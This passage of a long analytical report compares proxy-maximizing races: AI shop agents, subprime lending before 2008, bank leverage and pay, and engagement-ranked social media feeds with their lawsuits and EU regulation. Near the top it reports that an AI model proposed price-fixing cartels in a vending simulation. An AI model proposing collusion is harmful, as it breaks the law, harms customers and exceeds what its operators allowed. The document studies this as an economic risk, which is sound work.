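| Cutting corners saves little | Pollution control in most industries | Mostly, on the evidence from the vending simulation |
| Rivals can copy the shortcut at once | Delaware and its competitors | Only if they know what the shortcut is |

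The California effect is weaker for agents than for cars because K, the cost of making a second version, is close to zero. A chain of snack shops could use a bounded agent in California and a maximizing one in Nevada by changing a sentence in the instructions, so it has no reason to use the bounded agent in other states. Customers in both states buy the same soda, so a bounded agent is more like a clean factory, which doesn't change the product, than a clean car.

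Model builders are in a different position, because training a separate model for each market is expensive. If a large market required models to refuse to invent quotes or fix prices, builders might train every model to do so. But they could instead train one permissive model and add a filter only where the law requires it, which would lower K again.

The petrol software took a year or more to learn to keep prices high, which gave regulators time to notice. They may have less time with agents built on language models, which have already been trained on text about cartels. Claude Opus 5 proposed cartels in the vending simulation without years of practice. The petrol software also had real-time data on every rival's prices. Agents in online shops can often get the same data, but agents that negotiate privately with suppliers can't.

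Few companies that deploy agents face this kind of speed race, but one might if its agent is trying to buy the last cheap pallet of soda before a rival's agent does. Budish and his colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders and run an auction every tenth of a second or so, which would make a lead of a few millionths of a second almost worthless. An online marketplace could similarly collect agents' bids for a minute before choosing a winner, and its operator wouldn't need to know what any of the agents had been told to maximize.

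## What did the lending race before 2008 show?

Knight Capital lost its money within 45 minutes of its mistake. American lenders that lowered their standards for home loans in the early 2000s profited for years before taking losses, and by then many rivals had lowered their standards too.

A *subprime mortgage* is a home loan to someone with a poor or short credit history, usually at a higher interest rate. Lenders made about $600 billion of these loans in 2006, almost three times as much as in 2000, according to *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009). The subprime share of all new mortgages rose from 9% to 20%. A lender that approved borrowers whom careful rivals refused was in much the same position as a company that deploys a maximizing agent. It pursued a proxy, the volume of loans it could sell, and gained the business its rivals gave up.

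### Fees now, defaults later

A bank that keeps a mortgage for 30 years loses money if the borrower stops paying, so it has a reason to check the borrower's income. Many subprime lenders instead sold their loans within weeks. Investment banks pooled thousands of these loans and sold bonds backed by the borrowers' payments, a process called *securitization*. Most of the bonds had first claim on the payments, and rating agencies judged them very safe. Investment banks also kept some of the bonds and borrowed against them, often overnight, to buy more. Everyone in the chain earned a fee or a profit by passing the loans along.

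Suppose a lender has $10 million of its own money and borrows $90 million from a bank. Each month it makes $100 million of loans and sells them for a profit of 1%, or $1 million, after expenses. If the owners pay themselves the profits, they recover their stake in ten months. If the company collapses after five years, they have taken out $60 million and lost $10 million.

Now suppose the lender also accepts $20 million a month of loans to people it used to refuse, which adds $200,000 a month to its profit. If one month of these loans later loses 5% of its value, the investors lose $1 million. Under the condition G > D + rH, the lender would do better by refusing these borrowers only if more than a fifth of that loss came back to it.

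Lenders were supposed to bear some of the loss, because buyers could often make them take back loans whose borrowers stopped paying within the first few months. But if buyers returned a tenth of one month's loans, the lender in the example would need $10 million, which is all the money it has. New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders, went bankrupt in April 2007 after buyers returned bad loans and its banks cut off credit. It had promised to take back loans but never had enough money to do so in a downturn.

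Rising house prices hid the danger for several years, since a borrower who couldn't pay could sell the house or refinance. GAO (2009), the US Congress's auditor, reported a foreclosure rate on still-active subprime loans of 8% for those made in 2000 and 5% for those made in 2003. Loans from the last years of the boom did progressively worse. A lender that loosened its standards early would have seen little in its own records to suggest this was a mistake.

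### Evidence that competition lowered standards

Dell'Ariccia and his colleagues studied more than 50 million mortgage applications in 387 metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2006. They measured lending standards mainly by the share of applications that lenders refused, adjusting for local incomes, unemployment and other conditions. The table shows how much that share changed when each factor rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation.

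| What increased | Subprime lenders' refusal rate | Prime lenders' refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of applications | Down 4 points | Up |
| Number of competing lenders | Down 3 points | No significant change |
| Growth in house prices | Down 2 points | Down 1 point |

Subprime refusal rates had a standard deviation of 8 points, so the first two effects are large. Incumbent lenders also refused fewer people where new entrants to their local market took a larger share of subprime applications. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues conclude that the newcomers "forced" local lenders to cut standards. The newcomers paid 2.7% interest on their debts, compared with 2.9% for the incumbents. The incumbents couldn't match that rate, so they competed by accepting riskier borrowers.

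In theory, a boom makes this worse because it weakens the penalty for lax lending when profits are highest. Normally a lax lender attracts people whom other lenders have turned down, and loses money when they default. This discourages lowering standards even without a regulator. But when a market grows quickly, most applicants are new to it and few have been refused elsewhere. The lax lender then gets a better mix of borrowers, and checking each one may cost more than it saves.

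The data did not include credit scores, so refusals might have fallen because the applicants were better. To check this, Dell'Ariccia and his colleagues used almost 5 million applications from 2000 to estimate which borrowers lenders would normally refuse, and the pattern held. The version they published in 2012 puts more emphasis on growing demand for credit. According to its abstract on EconPapers, lenders in fast-growing areas also gave less weight to the size of a loan relative to the borrower's income. The evidence that standards fell in the boom is therefore stronger than the evidence that new rivals were the main cause.

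In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) tested whether lenders check borrowers less carefully when they expect to sell the loan. Investors were much readier to buy loans to people with a credit score of 620 or more. Someone who scores 621 is almost the same risk as someone who scores 619, so the two groups should default at about the same rate if lenders check them equally well. Among borrowers who had provided little documentation, those just above the 620 cutoff defaulted more often. In their working paper, Keys and colleagues estimated that doubling the volume of securitization went with about 20% more defaults, for example 12 in 100 loans instead of 10.

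Bubb and Kaufman (2011) dispute the explanation. The score of 620 also appeared in the underwriting advice of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to buy mortgages from lenders, so lenders may have checked people below 620 more closely because they were following that advice. Bubb and Kaufman found that defaults jumped at 620 even in a large group of loans where the rate of securitization didn't. Keys and his colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had wrongly mixed loans sold to Wall Street with loans sold to Fannie and Freddie. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) again found the effect in subprime loans with little documentation. Both sides accept that lenders were less careful just above 620. It is plausible that selling the loans caused this among subprime loans with little documentation, but this is unproven for the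 rest of the market.

Mian and Sufi (2009) found in *The Consequences of Mortgage Credit Expansion* that between 2002 and 2005, mortgage lending grew fastest in ZIP codes with many subprime borrowers, although incomes there were falling compared with other areas. Credit and income had not moved in opposite directions at any other time in the previous 18 years.

Critics found that households across the income range took part in the boom. *Cross-Sectional Patterns of Mortgage Debt during the Housing Boom* (2019) reports that debt grew by about 73% among the poorest fifth of households between 2001 and 2007, and by 85% among the richest fifth. The disagreement is partly about how to measure income. Equitable Growth's *Mortgage fraud, income growth, and credit supply* explains that credit and income moved in opposite directions according to tax records, but together according to the incomes borrowers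 stated on their applications. Some of that gap may reflect richer people moving into poorer areas. But it would also appear if many applicants overstated their incomes, and lenders about to sell the loans had little reason to check. Stated income would then be a proxy that failed because people manipulated it, as the coffee roasters did with their revenue.

### How careful companies followed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had long set the standards for most American mortgages, because lenders wanted to be able to sell them their loans. Then investment banks began to package loans that the two companies wouldn't buy. In 2005 and 2006, Wall Street securitized a third more loans than Fannie and Freddie did, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

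Robert Levin, Fannie's former chief business officer, told the commission that the company worried about "losing relevance in the marketplace", according to Courthouse News. Golobay's *Former Fannie CEO says poor credit judgments sank GSEs* reports the claim that Fannie and Freddie explicitly changed their credit standards to win back market share after Wall Street began to set the terms in 2004. The loans they bought between 2005 and 2007 caused the losses that crippled them. They had thus resisted following Wall Street while the early loans were doing well and only began to follow it shortly before the loans did badly.

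The federal government had also set Fannie and Freddie targets for lending to poorer households. Peter Wallison, a member of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, argued in his *Dissenting Statement* that these targets, not competition between banks, drove standards down. Even so, he says the policy made Fannie and Freddie compete with the Federal Housing Administration, a government mortgage insurer, to lower standards.

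The targets may explain part of what Fannie and Freddie did, but they didn't apply to the Wall Street companies that took their business. The commission's majority found that Fannie and Freddie followed rather than led Wall Street into risky mortgages, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report*. Their subprime loans performed significantly better than those in private securities, according to HousingWire's *Subprime loans by Fannie, Freddie performed ‘better’, FCIC says* (2011). They lowered their standards less than their competitors did but still failed because they had very little capital to absorb losses.

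Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, made a famous remark about following competitors in July 2007, when he told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". The interview was about Citigroup's loans to private equity companies for buying other businesses, as the text reprinted in Popik's *We have to dance until the music stops* shows, though people often quote the remark as a comment on subprime lending. According to Time, Prince thought so much money was available that the trouble in subprime mortgages would not end the buyout boom.

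He was proved wrong within three months. In October, Citigroup expected to write off $1.4 billion on buyout loans and $1.3 billion on subprime securities it was holding for sale, according to Calculated Risk (2007). He left in November after another $11 billion of write-downs, and the US government eventually owned a third of the bank, according to CNNMoney.

The remark is still good evidence of how a manager reasons in a market with a tipping point. Prince expected the boom to end and kept lending anyway, presumably because a bank that stopped early would lose clients to banks that hadn't. The remark is weaker evidence about subprime, where he may not have seen the danger. He later told the commission that securitization was like a factory line, and that loan quality fell as the line needed more loans.

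### Did a rule change let banks triple their leverage?

*Leverage* is the use of borrowed money to buy more assets. If a bank has $30 of assets for each dollar of its own, a 3.3% fall in those assets wipes it out. A popular explanation of the crisis is that the SEC removed a 12-to-1 limit on leverage in 2004 and the big investment banks then went to 33 to 1. If this were true, the crisis would be a simple case of companies racing as soon as a regulator removed a cap.

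The economist Andrew Lo traced the story to an August 2008 article by Lee Pickard, a former SEC official. The New York Times ran a similar account that October, and well-known economists and legal scholars repeated it. But the 12-to-1 figure was a warning level in a test that covered only unsecured debt and did not apply to large brokers. Large brokers had to hold capital equal to at least 2% of what their customers owed them. The 2004 change kept that requirement but let the five largest firms use their own models, instead of fixed percentages, to calculate how much to discount their capital for risk.

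GAO found no explicit leverage limit on these firms before or after the change. It also published the ratio of assets to equity for four of the five.

| Company | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 18.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 24.2 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.7 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 17.2 | 21.6 | 31.9 |

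None of the four firms tripled its leverage. GAO points out that three of them had higher ratios in 1998 than in 2006, but by the end of 2007 three of the four had passed their 1998 levels. Merrill's ratio had risen by 85% since 2003, and the others' by 30 to 40%. These increases started from an unusually low point for two of the firms, and they brought leverage to levels that Wall Street had reached before.

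The rule may still have done some harm. In the blog post *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (The Baseline Scenario, 2012), James Kwak is not entirely convinced by Lo's example and notes that Lo paraphrased Pickard's claim. In the passage that Lo quotes, Pickard argued that under the old calculations the firms could not have borrowed so much without raising more capital. Showing that the 12-to-1 limit never applied doesn't refute that argument. SEC staff told GAO that the firms generally did not use their models to take larger positions, but the staff were defending their own program. Law professor John Coffee (2009) told the Senate that the SEC had in effect let the firms regulate themselves.

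A ratio of assets to capital also doesn't measure how risky the assets are. The rules for ordinary banks had the same weakness. They counted most mortgages at half their value and required capital of 8% of the result, so a $200,000 mortgage needed $8,000 of capital whether or not the lender had checked the borrower's income. A bank could lower its lending standards without breaking its limit. Similarly, if an owner caps an agent's budget but not its methods, the agent can take more risk without exceeding the budget.

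### What the bankers kept

The top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that failed in 2008, came out ahead over the period from 2000 to 2008. Early press coverage had assumed that they lost their fortunes along with their companies. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) estimates that cash bonuses and share sales brought them about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman. They lost a great deal on the shares they still held when the companies collapsed, but nobody took back their bonuses.

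Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied chief executives across the banking industry, and their findings seem to contradict this. The executives did not sell their shares before or during the crisis, there was no evidence that they had hedged against a fall, and they suffered extremely large losses. Banks whose chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders did no better, and perhaps somewhat worse. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses or more options did no worse.

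Both studies can be right, because they measure different things. Suppose an executive owned $100 million of shares in 2000, collected $250 million in bonuses and share sales over eight years, and then lost $400 million when the remaining shares became worthless. The executive would still be $150 million richer than in 2000. Bebchuk and his colleagues studied only two companies, chosen because both had failed, so their figures are weak evidence about other banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results count against the idea that bankers saw the collapse coming and sold their shares in time. Their results also make it hard to explain which banks did worst by how those banks paid their chief executives.

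A large penalty doesn't deter people who don't expect it. If the chief executives had known what was coming, their large shareholdings should have made them cautious. Instead they kept their shares, and misjudging the risk didn't ruin them because they had already cashed in enough. This is less sinister than a manager leaving before the penalty arrives, and perhaps more common.

### Failures, rescues and fines

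The lenders suffered market losses in 2007 and 2008, two or three years after the worst lending began. The largest legal settlements came at least five years after that.

| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | New Century | Went bankrupt |
| March 2008 | Bear Stearns | Agreed to a sale to JPMorgan Chase, with support from the Federal Reserve |
| July 2008 | Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender | Bank of America completed its purchase |
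| July 2008 | IndyMac | Regulators closed the bank |
| September 2008 | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | The government took control |
| September 2008 | Lehman Brothers | Went bankrupt |
| September 2008 | Merrill Lynch | Agreed to a sale to Bank of America |
| September 2008 | Washington Mutual | Regulators closed the bank and JPMorgan bought its business |
| November 2008 | Citigroup | Received a second rescue, with $20 billion of new capital |
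| November 2013 | JPMorgan | Settled for $13 billion |
| July 2014 | Citigroup | Settled for $7 billion |
| August 2014 | Bank of America | Settled for $16.65 billion |
| April 2016 | Goldman Sachs | Settled for about $5 billion |

The four settlements total almost $42 billion. The cost fell on people who held shares in 2013 and later, many of whom had bought them after the crisis. New Century and Lehman paid nothing comparable because they had gone out of business.

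Much of the damage fell on people who had no part in the lending. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that by early 2011 about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure, and more than 26 million Americans were out of work, could not find full-time work or had given up looking. Some of the families who lost their homes were the lenders' customers. But a worker who lost a job at a furniture factory because fewer people were buying houses was a third party, with no claim against any lender.

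### Did restraint pay?

Fannie and Freddie show what happens to a careful company that gives in. Some banks held back for longer, and their results were mixed.

JPMorgan had cut its exposure to subprime loans in 2006. It made a profit of more than $5 billion in 2008, while Citigroup lost more than $25 billion. JPMorgan was therefore strong enough to buy Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, for about $3.5 billion in total, and gained a large network of branches. But its $13 billion settlement covered securities that those two companies had sold, as well as its own. Jamie Dimon, its chief executive, wrote in 2015 that the bank would not make a deal like Bear Stearns again.

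Bank of America left subprime lending in 2001, well before the boom, and so gave up years of profits. In 2008 it bought Countrywide, a leader of that boom, and then agreed to buy Merrill Lynch. By January 2009 it needed government support, and most of the conduct behind its $16.65 billion settlement took place at those two companies. Wells Fargo, by contrast, refused to make mortgages whose balance could grow over time. It stayed profitable in 2008 and took over Wachovia, a rival that had bought a big lender of such loans. But in 2018 it paid about $2 billion over its own pre-crisis loans.

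In the race model, a restrained company does much better if it gets the prize when a reckless rival fails. These banks took on their failed rivals' liabilities along with the customers. But they chose to buy those rivals, and a cautious bank could instead have waited for the customers to come to it. None of the three was entirely restrained either, so their results can't show how much a consistently careful lender would have gained.

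A careful company also has to survive until its rivals fail. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo could rely on depositors and other lines of business. A small, careful lender that made only mortgages had no other business to rely on while its competitors were approving almost anyone, and it could easily have closed before the failures of 2007 showed that its caution was justified.

### From mortgages to maximizing agents

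The subprime lenders eventually lost their advantage, and several of the most aggressive ones disappeared, but this happened too late to keep Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and much of Wall Street from following them. Anyone who expects maximizing agents to fail on their own before rivals copy them has to explain why they would fail faster than these loans did.

A customer knows at once when an agent refuses a refund, whereas an investor in a mortgage bond might wait three years for the first sign of trouble. A shop also can't easily pass the consequences of its agent's behavior to someone else, as lenders did by selling their loans. The closest equivalent is a contract that makes the client bear any losses an agent causes, like the one JPMorgan uses. A company that made such contracts standard would have little reason to check its agent, just as subprime lenders had little reason to check borrowers.

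Other features of the crisis were specific to banking. A shop or a software company seldom borrows $30 for every dollar of its own, so a small loss wouldn't destroy it overnight. Deposit insurance also gives savers little reason to leave a reckless bank, and investors lent cheaply to Fannie and Freddie because they expected the government to back them. Both arrangements reduced the penalty for taking risks. They can't explain all of the reckless lending, because New Century lowered its standards as readily as other lenders even though it had no insured deposits and nobody rescued it.

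Rescues also depended on how many companies had followed. The government could let New Century go bankrupt in 2007, when few people outside the mortgage business would notice. By the end of 2008, so many large banks were in trouble that letting them all fail looked worse than saving them. No government would rescue a snack shop ruined by its agent. But if thousands of companies relied on agents from the same two or three builders, and those agents failed in the same way, the builders might well be able to count on help.

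## Have backlash and regulation weakened engagement-maximizing platforms?

Social media companies have pursued a proxy for well over a decade, and their revenue is still growing, whereas subprime lenders pursued one until their market collapsed. The social media proxy is *engagement*, meaning users' likes, comments, shares and viewing time. The companies sell advertising, so more attention from users usually brings more income. The software that chooses the posts doesn't run a business as a shop agent does, but like a maximizing agent, it seeks ever more engagement without a stopping point. It has also provoked far more lawsuits and regulation than any shop agent, which makes it a good test of whether such pressure works.

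### How a feed scores a post

For each post that a user could see, a model predicts the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The feed multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, then adds up the results:

score = Σ w_k p_k,

where p_k is the probability of reaction k and w_k is its weight. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

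The Wall Street Journal published some of the weights Facebook used to rank posts in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021). A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment thirty, with adjustments for how close the two people interacting were.

| Predicted reaction | Weight | A cousin's holiday photo | An angry political post |
|---|---|---|---|
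| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 8% |
| Substantial comment | 30 | 1% | 3% |
| Score | | 0.60 | 1.35 |

The political post scores much higher, although the user is more likely to respond to the photo. With equal weights, the photo would score 0.23 and the political post 0.16. The weights can favor angry posts even if nobody at the company wants them to.

Other platforms use similar formulas. *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (The New York Times, 2021) described an internal TikTok document with a formula that added predicted viewing time to likes and comments. The code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a like 0.5 points, a reply 13.5 and a report of abuse −369, so a 0.1% chance of a report canceled out a 74% chance of a like. A company can therefore include users' objections in what its system maximizes, as long as users report what bothers them.

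### What Facebook's staff found

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He presented this as a sacrifice and expected people to spend less time on the site. Facebook had already cut back on viral videos in late 2017, which reduced use by about 50 million hours a day, or two minutes per daily user. But according to The Wall Street Journal, the company also hoped to reverse a decline in comments and other interactions through 2017.

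Facebook's researchers warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Publishers and political parties had learned that outrage brought comments. One Polish party told the company that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Facebook wanted to encourage conversations between friends, but its ranking weights also rewarded arguments between strangers, an example of overoptimizing a proxy.

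Facebook made its ranking of posts less harmful where doing so did not reduce engagement. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021). In September 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry emoji in its ranking to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and violent content, and were just as active as before.

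A broader fix was harder to get approved. In 2020 staff proposed to stop rewarding posts for being likely to set off long chains of reshares. The company did this for civic and health topics. But according to an internal note from that April, quoted by the Journal, Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it meant a material loss of interactions. In the example above, removing the angry emoji alone wouldn't be enough, because the political post would still score 0.95 from its comments.

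### The price of restraint

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test how much a platform would lose if it stopped ranking by engagement. For three months around the 2020 US election, they gave some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first.

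On Facebook, people who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time than the average American user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so removing the ranking cut their time by about 21%. On Instagram the cut was about 11%, and people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead. A platform that gave up its ranked feed alone would therefore lose some of its users' time to rivals.

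Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026). If advertising income fell in proportion to time spent, a chronological feed for everyone would cost Meta between $22 billion and $42 billion a year. This estimate is crude. It may be too high, because Meta could show more ads per minute and the people in the study used its apps more than most. It may also be too low, because Meta's feeds now rely more on recommended videos from strangers, which a chronological feed of friends' posts can't replace.

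The chronological feed was also not clearly better for users. It reduced uncivil content but increased political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources, and it had no significant effect on polarization. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook took emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the ranked feed may have looked better than it normally would.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for 806 users with the latest posts from the accounts those users followed, and asked the users what they thought of both. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the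 algorithm's choices overall, but not its political ones. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, which is also only a proxy for users' interests, anger and hostility fell, but the feed may have favored posts from the user's own side.

In a 2023 experiment, published in 2026 as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. Moving people to the ranked feed increased their engagement and shifted some of their political views to the right. Moving people off it had no comparable effect, partly because they kept following the activists it had introduced them to. This suggests that turning off the ranking doesn't reverse its earlier effects.

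Restraint can sometimes increase engagement in the long run. In *Notifications: why less is more* (2022), Meta's data scientists describe a test in which they sent some Facebook users only the most useful notifications. Visits fell at first, but after about a year the change had increased them. A company that judged the test after a few weeks would have ended it. This is one company's account of a single success, and nobody has shown the same effect for the ranking of a whole feed.

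### TikTok and its imitators

TikTok took engagement ranking further than Facebook had. Its main feed, For You, plays one video after another and learns from how long the user watches each. This weakened the network effects that protected older platforms, because a new user could enjoy TikTok without having friends there or following any accounts.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | ByteDance launches TikTok outside China |
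| August 2018 | TikTok absorbs the video app Musical.ly and its users |
| August 2020 | Instagram launches Reels in the US and more than 50 other countries |
| September 2020 | YouTube begins testing Shorts in India, which had banned TikTok in June |
| July 2021 | Shorts reaches more than 100 countries |
| September 2021 | TikTok announces a billion monthly users |
| June 2022 | YouTube announces 1.5 billion monthly users for Shorts |
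| October 2025 | Meta puts the run rate of its Reels revenue above $50 billion |

Facebook and YouTube were already maximizing engagement, so TikTok was not breaking with restrained rivals. Its rise still shows how quickly companies copy a more effective way of maximizing engagement. Instagram launched Reels two years after TikTok's merger with Musical.ly, even though advertisers paid less for Reels than for ordinary posts. Meta said in 2022 that this was costing it about $500 million a quarter. According to an internal Meta document from that year, reported by the Journal, Instagram users watched Reels for 17.6 million hours a day, less than a tenth of TikTok's total.

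Meta had good reason to accept the loss. In February 2022 it reported that Facebook's daily users had fallen slightly, named TikTok as a competitor and lost more than $230 billion of market value in a day. Apple's new privacy rules, which had made advertising less effective, caused some of the drop in value, but no fine or verdict has cost Meta nearly as much.

### What the courts have charged

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, in the first of thousands of similar cases to reach trial. Meta has appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). The second trial had two teenage plaintiffs. Meta settled with the last of them just after jury selection began (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). Snapchat's owner, the only defendant left, settled a few days later (Reuters,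 *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

The table sets the largest sums beside the annual revenue of the company that owes them.

| Case | Sum | Annual revenue | Time to earn it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission, privacy (2019) | $5 billion | Facebook, $71 billion | 26 days | Over 3 years after Facebook learned of the misuse |
| Los Angeles verdict (March 2026) | $6 million, shared with YouTube | Meta, $201 billion | 16 minutes | About a decade after the plaintiff began using the apps |
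| New Mexico, child safety (2026) | $942 million | Meta, $201 billion | 41 hours | Over 2 years after the state sued |
| TikTok, children's data (August 2026) | $400 million | ByteDance, perhaps $186 billion | 19 hours | 2 years after the government sued |
| Settlement with 47 states (August 2026) | $12 billion to $17.1 billion | Meta, $201 billion | 22 to 31 days | 5 years after the first press reports |
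| New Mexico, privacy (October 2026) | $25 billion | Meta, $201 billion | 45 days | Nearly 11 years after Facebook learned of the misuse |
| YouTube, school districts (not final) | About $3 billion | YouTube, about $60 billion | 18 days | Nearly 4 years after the first schools sued |

The two privacy cases are about the data on millions of Facebook users that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained, not about feed ranking. Facebook knew of the misuse in December 2015, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*. The $25 billion penalty is on hold while Meta appeals, according to IBTimes Australia's *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico*.

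The size of that judgment depended heavily on what the court counted as a violation. The jury found nearly 43.9 million violations, which came to $219.5 billion at the legal maximum of $5,000 each, before the judge reduced the total. The reduced penalty is still larger than Meta's deal with 47 states. An analyst quoted in Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) expected little effect on Meta's value, which was nearly $2 trillion.

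The settlement with the states is also smaller than it looks, because Meta will pay it over ten years. Paid in equal installments and discounted at 10% a year, the $12 billion would be worth about $7.6 billion today. Meta earned about twice that in a single quarter. In NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom called the sum "hardly a body blow". The four states whose case went to trial had sought roughly $200 billion, according to Entrepreneur's *How Meta's $17.1 Billion Settlement Will Change Social Media*.

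About 9,800 cases are pending, including some 2,000 from school districts (Morris, *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*). If the other 7,800 settled for $2.5 million each, the four biggest platforms would together owe $19.5 billion. Most would probably settle for less, since lawyers tend to bring their strongest cases first. Plaintiffs also have to show that the platform caused their illness, which is difficult. A US National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

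The Straits Times' *YouTube finalising multibillion-dollar settlement with US schools over social media addiction claims* reports that YouTube's deal with the schools still needs approval from most of the districts.

### Have any remedies changed what feeds maximize?

Most of the remedies limit how long or in what way young people use a feed, but don't change its objective of maximizing engagement. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms for users under 18. They include a two-hour daily limit and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, and a ban on showing like counts. Within the two hours, Meta can still design the feed to get as much engagement as possible.

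One term does affect the objective, by letting users under 18 choose a feed that no algorithm has personalized. But they have to opt in, and a teenager quoted by Stocktonia urged Meta to make it the default. The EU has required large platforms to offer everyone a similar option since 2023. In October 2025 a Dutch court found that Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the personalized feed after they had chosen the alternative, and ordered Meta to respect their choice.

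The money at stake may explain why Meta conceded so much on teenagers. Raffoul and colleagues (2023) estimated that Instagram earned about $4.8 billion from American users under 18 in 2022. If that revenue has grown as fast as Meta's overall revenue, and a chronological feed would cut it by 11%, ranking earns Meta about $0.9 billion a year from these users. The settlement costs at least $1.2 billion a year for ten years, so Meta is probably paying more than it will gain from ranking teenagers' feeds during that time, although it keeps the gains from earlier years. Ranking adults' feeds may be worth tens of billions a year, far more than any American penalty.

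*Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (Bond, 2026) explains that Meta pays the last $5 billion only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap reach similar deals, in which case the daily limit would fall from two hours to one. Meta publicly called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules, saying that teenagers move between dozens of apps. This is the position of Schelling's hockey player, who would wear a helmet if everyone had to. The rules would also help Meta by binding its strongest competitor for teenagers' time.

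European regulators have come closer to targeting engagement maximization. The Digital Services Act lets the European Commission fine a large platform up to 6% of its global turnover.

- In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, notes that ByteDance hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the largest fine would be about $11 billion.
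- In July it made a similar finding about Meta, as Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reported. Meta could face a fine of up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026).
- In November it turned to the recommendations themselves, as described in Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The more a user watches videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the algorithm offers.

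The November finding is the most important for this question. According to Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri*, the Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to recommend videos and instead give more weight to users' stated preferences. That would remove the main term from TikTok's formula. But the finding is preliminary, and the investigation began more than two years ago. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

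Even the largest possible fine would probably be too small to make a platform change its ranking. In the earlier model, with a four-year average wait, a fine deters only if it is at least four times the yearly gain. If ranking adds 11 to 21% to a platform's revenue, the fine would have to be roughly 45 to 85% of annual revenue, but the maximum is 6%. The Commission can also impose daily payments until a company complies, which would work much better because the total would grow for as long as the violation continued.

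California and other American states have passed laws that directly restrict personalized feeds for minors. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), Meta asks a federal court to strike down California's restrictions. Bond reports that New York, Utah, Virginia and other states have limited children's use of social media, and that courts have blocked some of these laws on free speech grounds. Federal bills have repeatedly failed.

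Age limits can protect children by keeping them off the feed, but they don't change the feed for older users. In December 2025 Australia became the first country to ban social media for children under 16, with fines of up to A$49.5 million, about what Meta earns in an hour and a half. Platforms reported removing 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. Britain, Canada, Denmark, Indonesia and New Zealand have said they will follow, but a French ban for under-15s failed on constitutional grounds.

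### Why users and advertisers stay

Advertisers, rather than users, pay for the feed, and they have rarely punished a platform for long. More than 1,000 companies joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech in July 2020, but its revenue rose 22% that quarter because millions of small businesses kept buying ads.

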